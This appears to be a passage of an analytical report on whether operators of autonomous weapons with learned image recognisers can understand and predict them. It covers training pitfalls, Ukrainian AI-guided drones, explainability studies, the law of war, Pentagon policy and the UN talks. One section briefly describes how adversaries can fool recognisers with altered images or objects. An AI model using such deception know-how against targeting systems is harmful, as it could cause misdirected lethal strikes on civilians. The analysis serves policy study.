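Before sending a weapon to search an area for tanks, an operator can ask its engineers which harmless objects it might attack. If the engineers wrote the weapon's rules, they can usually work out an answer, such as bulldozers. If the weapon learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, they can report how often it was wrong in tests, but they may not be able to predict which objects it will mistake for tanks.

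Learning a weapon's behaviour from data weakens the argument that operators can leave the mechanism to engineers, because the engineers do not fully understand it either. Ukraine has used such weapons on a large scale since 2025, with learned image recognition steering attack drones over the last stretch of their flight.

### How a weapon learns to recognise a tank

Phalanx treats an object as a threat if its speed and path fall within set ranges. An engineer can read that rule and work out what else would satisfy it, including aircraft that nobody has tested it against. Nobody has written a good rule of this kind for finding tanks in ordinary video, because a tank looks different from every angle and may be muddy, half hidden or on fire.

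Engineers collect pictures, label each one "tank" or "other", and train a neural network on them. The network is a long calculation that turns the brightness values of all the pixels into a single score, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. For each picture, the training software compares the network's score with the label, then nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

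A toy version with two weights shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the recogniser registers only whether a picture contains a gun barrel and whether it contains mud, counting each as 1 or 0:

**score = (first weight × barrel) + (second weight × mud)**

The score should be 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else. After each picture, the software adjusts each weight:

**change in weight = 0.1 × (correct score − actual score) × input**

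In the training pictures, every tank stands in a muddy field and every other vehicle is on a clean road. The recogniser has one weight for the tank and one for the mud, and both start at 0. They rise to 0.1 after the first tank and 0.18 after the second, and eventually settle at 0.5. The recogniser then scores every tank in the training pictures 1 and every other vehicle 0. But a tank on a clean road would score 0.5, and so would a tractor in a muddy field.

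The training software worked as intended. It gave the barrel and the mud the same weight because nothing in the pictures showed which one mattered.

An engineer can spot this problem by looking at two weights, but a real network has millions, and usually no single weight stands for mud. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too big for anyone to check, from systems that are opaque in principle, because not even their developers could follow them. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both.

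### Why the manual gets thinner

Engineers can still measure how well a recogniser works. In one way this is easier than testing a missile, because they can show the recogniser a million pictures without destroying anything. If it wrongly accepted none of a million varied pictures of harmless vehicles, the rule of three would put its false acceptance rate below 3 in a million.

That figure would apply only to scenes like those in the pictures. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a common procedure in which developers split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. In the toy example, every tank in the test pictures would be standing in mud too, so the recogniser would score perfectly.

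Engineers fill the gaps between a conventional missile's test firings with parts tests and simulation, but neither works as well for a trained network. Engineers can seldom test one part of the network, such as a "barrel detector", on its own. Simulated pictures help only if they resemble real ones in every way that affects the network's score, and nobody can list all those ways. The network can also give very different scores to two pictures that look almost the same to a person, so good results at 500 and 1,000 metres do not guarantee a good result at 750.

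As a result, the manual is less helpful to the crew. They can act on a warning like "May attack bulldozers", but "Wrongly accepts 1% of other vehicles" is much less useful because they still don't know which vehicles to worry about. Engineers can sort the known errors by vehicle, season and light, and write a warning for each group, but only for the groups they thought to test.

The amount of training data is a poor guide to what a weapon can handle. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile has software that learned from more than 800,000 image frames and can lock onto stationary targets without the operator in an emergency. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that this is enough. The comparison is a little harsh, since carefully chosen stills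 can show much more variety than continuous video. But the frame count doesn't show whether the data covers 10,000 vehicles in every season or 50 vehicles in one summer.

### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

The appearance of soldiers and equipment keeps changing during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes its soldiers harder for an existing system to classify. Russian crews in Ukraine have built metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and a recogniser trained on bare tanks might well miss these. A soldier can report seeing something strange, but a network may give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training pictures.

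Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns", meaning that developers can be sure a system will sometimes fail without being able to say how. In announcing his report on the subject, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2021) quoted him as saying that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Nobody foresaw the Patriot's clock error or many of the Sparrow's faults either, so "unique" goes too far. The difference is clearer after a failure. Investigators traced the Patriot failure to an arithmetic error, and anyone could then calculate when it would happen again. When a learned recogniser makes a mistake, engineers can add the picture to the training data, but they cannot be sure they have removed the cause.

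Sometimes operators cannot tell what happened. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Lancet's automatic lock-on mode reportedly had glitches at the time.

Enemies can also cause mistakes on purpose. Armies have always used camouflage and decoys, but those mostly had to fool people. In a 2013 laboratory experiment, researchers altered a picture of a school bus so slightly that people could see no difference, but an image-recognition system labelled it an ostrich. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from this example. If an enemy fooled a weapon in this way, an operator watching the same video might not notice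 anything wrong.

Deceiving a weapon in the field is harder, because the researchers could adjust individual pixels and had full access to the recogniser, while an enemy has to alter a real object that the weapon approaches from a changing angle. Still, testing a recogniser only on ordinary pictures shows little about how it performs against an opponent trying to fool it.

### A new version every few weeks

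The natural response to a new trick or a new kind of vehicle is to retrain the recogniser. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a version can be replaced before anyone has fully reviewed it.

Retraining can change many weights at once, so a version that has learned to ignore tractors may start accepting as a target something the old version ignored. Engineers can guard against this by keeping all their old test pictures and running every new version on them, which takes little effort. But this reveals new errors only if they occur in the old scenes.

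Operators' experience goes out of date too. Suppose a crew flies five drones a day for 20 days and never sees one follow the wrong object. By the rule of three, the crew can be fairly confident that this happens on fewer than 3% of flights. If a new version arrives on day 21, most of what the crew has learned is probably still true, but the crew can't tell which part.

A hundred such crews sharing reports would have 10,000 flights between them, enough to bring the limit down to 0.03% if they all flew the same version in similar conditions and noticed every mistake. But they may miss some mistakes, because jamming often cuts the video link near the target, which is one of the main reasons for giving a drone this kind of guidance. The crew may then never see what the drone hit unless another drone is filming.

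### What Ukraine has fielded

AI guidance could be used on millions of drones. By 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. A pilot flies an FPV drone by watching video from its camera. The total includes drones with and without AI. The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

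In a typical short-range attack, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the video and marks it. Machine-vision software then tracks the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. Litnarovych writes in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets and Offering the Tech* that this stage covers the final several hundred metres.

When the pilot marks the vehicle, the drone decides about as much as a Javelin does. Its software only has to follow an object that a person has already identified. Learned software can still lose the vehicle or switch to another one beside it, but the pilot knows what the target was meant to be. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise reports that these systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own.

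Some systems leave more of the targeting to software. Wood, Robbins and colleagues distinguish drones that use autonomy as a backup in case the link fails from weapons that make the final choice of target within limits set by people. Ukraine's long-range drones may be moving toward the second kind. According to a ministry's account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Near the target, its computers take over from manual guidance and analyse live video to identify military equipment. The account does not make clear whether a person has already selected the particular object.

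A Russian security source said that most of the drones attacking Russia fly preset routes, but that people still actively control some of those sent against the most valuable targets. Janes, the defence publisher, reported this from the Russian state agency Tass. Because the source is Russian, this is weak evidence of Ukrainian practice.

Figures for how well the guidance works are easy to find but hard to compare:

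- *An outside analyst's estimate.* Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.
- *A maker's claim.* The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50 and puts the improvement at up to four times the success rate of drones under manual control.
- *An enemy's assessment.* A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones gave the Hornet, an American-developed drone with AI guidance, a success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

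None of these hit rates comes from Ukrainian officials. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that drones in the Hornet's range class made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, as assessed by outside analysts. That figure indicates how much the drones were used, not how often they succeeded, because it excludes drones that missed.

If Bondar's estimate is right, the guidance reduces the number of drones a unit needs for each hit from about seven, at a 15% success rate, to between one and two, at 75%. Much of that gain would come from continuing the attack after jamming cuts the link, which does not require the software to recognise targets better than a pilot does.

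Accounts of how well AI guidance works in the war vary. Bohdan, a drone operator, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, said that Russia had done better by controlling drones through optical fibre, which nobody can jam. Later in the war, Trench Art argued that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem.

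All of these figures measure how often a drone hits something, so a drone that switches to the wrong lorry and destroys it may count as a success. This is a serious gap when judging what operators need to know.

### Is a soldier just as unpredictable?

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) used the example of the tunnel-mapping drone to argue that a reliable machine can still be unpredictable because its surroundings are unpredictable. Wood replied that soldiers and even simple programs are unpredictable in the same way, and that what matters is whether people can predict what a machine will do when it meets a particular thing.

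That reply is a weak defence of learned recognisers, because they are the machines most likely to fail Wood's own test. The crew of a radar-homing missile can say what it will do if it detects a certain signal, but the crew of a weapon with a trained recogniser may not be able to say what it will do if it encounters a tractor in the rain. Its engineers may not know either unless they have tested that case.

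The comparison with soldiers also fails here. A commander has a good idea of what a soldier might mistake for a tank, because the commander has similar eyes and has probably made similar mistakes. Soldiers can stop and ask when they find something the briefing did not mention. They also differ from one another, so if one mistakes a tractor for a tank, the next may not, but every drone running the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions.

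A recogniser could make half as many mistakes as a soldier and still be harder to use, if a commander could predict the soldier's mistakes but not the recogniser's.

Wood's comparison with dogs is closer. A military dog's handler learns which situations are likely to cause trouble, and Wood wants people to train alongside opaque systems in the same way, ideally with one handler for each system or small group of systems.

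A dog and its handler may work together for years, though, and the dog changes slowly. An attack drone that is used only once gives its handler no time to get to know it, so the handler would have to get to know the software instead, and that may change every few weeks. The idea suits a reusable aircraft with stable software much better than a cheap drone.

### Would explanations help?

Explainable AI methods give people reasons for a system's outputs. For image recognisers, the explanation is often a heat map that highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the output. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a large programme on these methods, partly so that soldiers would know when to trust their machines.

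*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) argues for explanations throughout a weapon's life. In simulated tests, explanations would show which cues the weapon used, so operators could decide more sensibly which tasks to give it. In combat, they could let supervisors notice early that its analysis was going wrong. Salmanowitz also suggests programming a weapon to attack only if its own explanation meets certain criteria.

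Lindelauf and Meerveld's *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) treats explanation as the starting point for trust, and the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) argues for giving explanation a higher priority in targeting.

The toy recogniser shows why the idea is attractive. A heat map of a tank picture would have highlighted the mud as strongly as the barrel, and the engineers would have known to collect pictures of tanks on roads. Wood agrees that explanations are valuable for this kind of work, but there is disagreement about whether they help the people who use the weapon.

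Wood argues that a weapon's explanations are useless during its mission if nobody is watching to read them. Reading them beforehand does not help much either. The weapon's output can depend on angle, temperature and light, and any list of what might affect it that was short enough to use would leave out things that matter.

Supervisors can at least read an explanation as the weapon produces it, but they face a similar choice. A brief explanation may omit the cue that misled the weapon, and a full one may require more time and technical knowledge than they have. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can use another.

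An explanation can also be misleading. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image-recognition system is given a picture of a dog. A heat map of the evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky looks remarkably similar to one of the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Such a map shows which pixels matter, but not why they count as a husky rather than a flute.

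This is a problem for Salmanowitz's idea of having the weapon check its own explanation. If the check were whether the heat map is centred on the vehicle, a tractor could pass as easily as a tank. A different kind of explanation might do better, but someone would have to test the explanations as carefully as they test the weapon.

### What experiments on explanations have found

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants saw a few examples of a recogniser's answers and then tried to predict its answers to new pictures. Participants given uninformative heat maps as explanations did worse than those given no explanation. Wood thinks operators need to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour, so a bad explanation can damage their most important knowledge.

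*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved visual puzzles with different kinds of help. They got 24.6% right on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% right when shown an AI's answer. Adding explanations, heat maps or the AI's estimated probabilities made no statistically significant difference.

The kinds of help did seem to affect which mistakes people made:

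| Help given with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Estimated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On these figures, written explanations would produce more correct answers only if the AI were right more than about 72% of the time. A weapon's recogniser might well be that accurate. But in an attack, accepting a wrong identification is more serious than rejecting a correct one, because it may kill a family in a car rather than let a tank escape. The difference in recovery rates comes from a puzzle task and is only descriptive, so it justifies testing explanations on real crews, not banning them.

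One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without checking what it contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study that found this. Participants dealt best with wrong AI answers under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users stop and consider why the AI might be wrong. This is unlikely to work for a Phalanx crew with five seconds, though it could for an analyst with ten minutes.

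A small comparison in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) was more encouraging. Experts got 81.7% of answers right with heat maps and 75% without them. If the maps made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the benefit is uncertain.

The most relevant military evidence comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The system recommends targets to people rather than attacking by itself.

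*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no automation bias. The gap between the human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

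This shows that explanations can change how much soldiers rely on AI, but a smaller gap is an improvement only if the AI deserves as much trust as the officers. If many of the AI's recommendations were wrong, approving more of them would make things worse. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### Can good judgement replace understanding?

Wood and Rebera accept that many weapons will stay opaque, and look to the people who use them for a remedy. They first explain why opacity and autonomy are worse together than apart.

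When a weapon is both opaque and autonomous, people may be unable either to foresee its mistakes or to stop them. An opaque system that only makes recommendations might mark an unarmed person as a threat when nobody could have foreseen it, but someone can look at the video, see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If a weapon is autonomous but its rules are clear, nobody may be able to intervene, but its operators can work out its likely mistakes beforehand and keep it away from places where those mistakes would do harm.

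Their remedy is practical judgement, which they describe as a trained ability to see what matters in a situation, including things no rulebook lists. They want armed forces to develop it through experience and character, much as the forces already do with officers. An officer with good judgement would learn how an opaque system tends to behave, notice when it was near its limits and admit how little anyone knew.

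Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that runs down with tiredness and stress. In their view, a commander should not use an opaque system unless working without it would leave the commander too exhausted to make later decisions well, and neither other people nor simpler machines can take on enough of the work. For example, a commander expecting attacks on several fronts might let an opaque system handle incoming missiles and drones to keep thinking clearly about everything else.

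They even suggest that anyone who delegates tasks this way should have almost no judgement left by the end of the day, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This seems unwise in a war. A commander who has no judgement left by evening cannot deal with an attack that night, and tired people often misjudge how tired they are.

A harder case is a recogniser whose possible errors nobody knows. Suppose it mistakes lorries carrying long pipes for targets, and no such lorry appeared in any test. Even a wise commander would have no reason to avoid those lorries in particular, because judgement grows through feedback and the commander has had none about this error.

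The commander could still set limits on place, time and number of weapons, which work whatever the error turns out to be and require no knowledge of the network. If only three other vehicles could enter the area before the search ends, the weapons can wrongly attack at most three, even if the false acceptance rate is 100%. Sending only two single-use drones lowers that maximum to two. People near those vehicles would still be at risk.

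This approach works best where there is little else to hit. Similarly, Wood is relaxed about the opaque AI pilots that beat humans in DARPA's simulated dogfights because a fighter in close combat is unlikely to attack the wrong thing. On a road with 200 other vehicles, the weapon could hit any of them by mistake, so the commander needs a trustworthy error rate or some idea of what the recogniser confuses with a target.

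Developers could help by telling crews what the training pictures contained, even when they can't list the weapon's errors. A crew that knows all the pictures were taken in summer has a good reason to distrust the weapon in snow. But this would not have helped the users of the toy recogniser. They could have read that it had learned from hundreds of pictures of tanks in fields and seen nothing to worry about.

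Wood and Rebera concede much of this. They present judgement as an addition to testing and rules, and they say that anyone setting limits on a system needs at least a basic grasp of what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. Someone without that grasp should not use the system, and a superior should withhold it from anyone who lacks the judgement to decide. The rule is sensible, but a commander is most likely to break it when attacks come from every side and the opaque system is the only help available.

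## What do military rules and the law of war require operators to understand?

The law of war already implies something close to Wood and Rebera's rule that someone without a basic grasp of a weapon's likely mistakes should not use it. Although the law contains no test of technical knowledge, the people who plan, order and carry out attacks have duties they can meet only if they can foresee roughly what their weapon will do.

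Most of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality as binding custom and reviews its new weapons as a matter of policy.

### Four duties and the foresight they need

| Duty | What the law requires | What someone must be able to foresee |
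|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects | What the weapon will hit, and what it might hit instead |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target proves to be civilian | How the weapon compares with the alternatives, and whether anyone can stop it |
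| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How often the weapon hits the wrong thing, how far its blast reaches and who is likely to be there |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | How the weapon behaves in its normal, expected use |

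To respect distinction, a Javelin gunner mainly has to identify the object in the brackets and know that the missile will fly to it. Anews points out that the commander of a searching weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when or where. That uncertainty alone does not make the attack unlawful, but the law bans attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A commander with no idea what a weapon might hit has little basis for judging an attack lawful.

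Precautions include the choice of weapon, so a commander who could use either a Javelin or a searching weapon against the same tank needs to know which is more likely to hurt civilians. The duty to call off an attack is harder to apply, because nobody can recall a Javelin after launch. The same is true of an artillery shell, and the law forbids neither, but the crew has to finish its checks before firing.

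Proportionality can depend on numbers that only testing can supply. In the earlier example of a district with 200 harmless vehicles, a recogniser that wrongly accepts 1% of them will attack two on average. If each carries 1.5 civilians, the commander should expect to hit three civilians. If the true rate is 3%, the commander should expect to hit nine. Lawyers could argue over whether predictable mistakes fall under proportionality or distinction, but the commander needs the error rate in either case.

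The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a crime. A crew that attacks a bulldozer because nobody had discovered the weapon's weakness is in a better legal position than a crew that does so because it never read the warning.

Article 36 applies to governments rather than to crews. A reviewer has to consider the weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. For a conventional missile, test results and a description of the seeker may be enough. For a learned recogniser, someone has to judge whether the test pictures resemble the places where forces will use it, which requires some knowledge of how developers trained it. Of the four duties, this one comes closest to requiring knowledge of how the weapon works, but the reviewer's technical adviser needs that knowledge, not the operator. The protocol also leaves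 open whether a retrained recogniser counts as a new weapon, which is a problem when developers release a new version every few weeks.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instructs American forces to meet similar expectations. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rest of the directive is more specific about what commanders and operators should know.

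The armed services must certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. "Functioning" could mean the mechanism, but here it more likely means the rough facts that a Javelin gunner already learns, such as that the seeker follows a heat picture.

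Controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". They must make clear which actions the person performs and which the system does, report the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address problems seen in several of the accidents with supervised systems. The officer who readied Patriot launchers in 2003 needed to know the batteries' mode, and the crew of the Gettysburg needed to know that their identification equipment was not working.

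The directive requires realistic testing that includes opponents who adapt. The tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. Testers must also check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and reviewers of new autonomous weapons must confirm that engineers can reprogram them quickly if they behave in unintended ways. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

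Two provisions cover more than how a weapon behaves. The first concerns explaining the weapon's technology and data sources, and it applies to "relevant personnel". The second is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and it calls for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology" and of how developers built it. The directive does not define "relevant personnel", so engineers can probably satisfy both provisions on behalf of the crew. A strict reading could exclude many learned recognisers, because even their engineers cannot fully explain them, but the word "appropriate" makes that reading easy to avoid.

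The word "appropriate" is also why the directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the situation. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has less time to exercise judgement than a crew planning a strike for the next day. But people can rarely show that anyone has broken such a loose standard.

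### Why fire-and-forget weapons face fewer checks

All the weapons in the next table need testing, training, clear controls and a legal review, but only some also need approval from senior officials.

| A new weapon similar to | Pentagon category | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin | Semi-autonomous | None |
| Phalanx, defending its own ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | None, if it attacks objects rather than people and the purpose is to stop urgent or mass attacks |
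| LOCAAS, the munition that hunted missile launchers | Autonomous | Once before formal development and again before fielding |

Each stage requires the agreement of three officials: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for either research or acquisition. Among other things, they check before development that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and before fielding that the training and controls let people exercise judgement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process if there is an urgent military need.

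An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected opponents change enough to take it outside the original approval. This partly solves the problem of retraining, but a retrained version could behave differently in a few situations without anyone considering the change substantial.

The lighter treatment of fire-and-forget weapons makes sense because a person has already chosen the target, which removes many of the ways a weapon can surprise its operator. It also relies heavily on the crew's tactics. No senior official checks whether a crew will keep other ships out of the area an anti-ship missile's seeker will search, and the missiles that sank the *Atlantic Conveyor* would have counted as semi-autonomous. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, but they have to recognise when they are doing so.

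The exemption for supervised defences is harder to justify on safety grounds, because such systems have killed friendly aircrew. The better argument is necessity, since a ship or base may have no other way to survive a large attack.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. These included blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting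 ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, so using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Pentagon officials replied that the law and the department's own policies already limit what it can do, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product may support.

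The dispute concerned only some uses of AI in targeting. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

Anthropic said it wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons because of how they behave, rather than because their workings are opaque. This restriction resembles the limits that engineers pass on to missile crews, except that Anthropic wanted to enforce it by contract. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, rather than companies, answer for how a country fights. But a model's makers often know the most about where it fails, and deciding who has the final say doesn't establish whether the model is reliable enough. The armed forces still have to find that out by testing the model at least as thoroughly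 as its maker does.

### The April doctrine and the overdue directive

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that faster wars and rival countries' AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

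If AI starts the action and a person monitors it, the operator has much the same job as a Patriot crew, including the difficulties of supervising a fast machine. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this can be consistent with the chapter, which concerns the future.

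On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant temporary exceptions.

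The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that does not include explainability. Reliable systems perform as required under given conditions, and robust ones keep performing when conditions change. People can monitor and correct a controllable system. They can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable one to pursue set objectives, which requires someone to partly understand the mechanism. The White House also ordered a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI, which fits the view that users mainly need to know what a system can and cannot do.

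Some members of Congress worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces.

A Senate committee instead tried to write parts of the 2023 directive into law. According to Liang, its June draft of the annual defence bill would require ways for people to supervise and stop these systems, along with records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses, which could be especially useful to operators because crews could learn from one another's close calls. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

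The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS, and there was no public sign of it in early December. The directive may exist unpublished, since the Pentagon also kept its targeting doctrine from the public, but outsiders cannot say what it changes. The 2023 edition remains the latest public version.

The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with a new command for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on an internal memo of 30 November that targets October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The memo also sets a deadline of 4 December for directing the armed services on career fields in robotics. Specialist careers could give operators more time to learn how particular systems behave, time that Patriot crews often lacked.

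### Ten AI projects

How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance is a separate question. In October, the US Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

The watchdog surveyed one official from each project, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes. It compared the projects with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring in use. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps toward following them, but the officials also reported some gaps:

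- Six had identified risks in using their project in real operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not match the responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

A team that has found risks can warn users about them, so the first figure is not necessarily bad news. The third is more worrying for anyone who relies on a learned system, because new kinds of mistakes may go unnoticed.

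Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also non-binding guidance. The Pentagon office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The watchdog recommended fixing the staffing and clarifying who is responsible for oversight. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October.

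### The Red Cross and Britain

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, but not all autonomous weapons. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, said the aim was a set of "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

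The Red Cross standard applies to a weapon's effects rather than its workings, so it does not require operators to understand circuits or code. The crew of a Harpy can predict that it will attack radars on certain frequencies, and can explain a particular attack by pointing to the signal that matched. But the standard requires explanation as well as prediction, and some weapons might allow only prediction. Suppose a learned recogniser has performed very well in every test, but nobody can say why it accepts one vehicle and rejects another. On Wood's argument, users could rely on it if they could predict its behaviour well enough. Under the Red Cross standard, it might be illegal, depending on how strictly governments interpreted "sufficiently".

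In a working paper for UN talks in August, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". These include tanks and warships, which are military whoever uses them. A house becomes a military objective only if, for example, fighters use it as a base, and its shape doesn't reveal that. The proposal would therefore restrict searching weapons to targets whose appearance is the best guide to their legal status.

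The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI uses broader terms. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not require real-time supervision, because people can also exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance. The policy also requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. Understanding the outputs means knowing how a system behaves, but understanding the system itself could mean knowing more. Like the American directive, the policy leaves open how much understanding is "appropriate".

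### What the UN talks kept and dropped

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. By December 2025, the working draft by the treaty's expert group (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) restated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's chair had asked whether people could exercise that control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, operators might exercise enough control by choosing the search area carefully.

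The draft that governments discussed in March 2026 also listed measures to improve users' "functional understanding" of these weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures as a key part of meaningful human control. Although the coalition is among the strongest critics of autonomous weapons, it was asking for users to have knowledge close to what a missile crew already receives.

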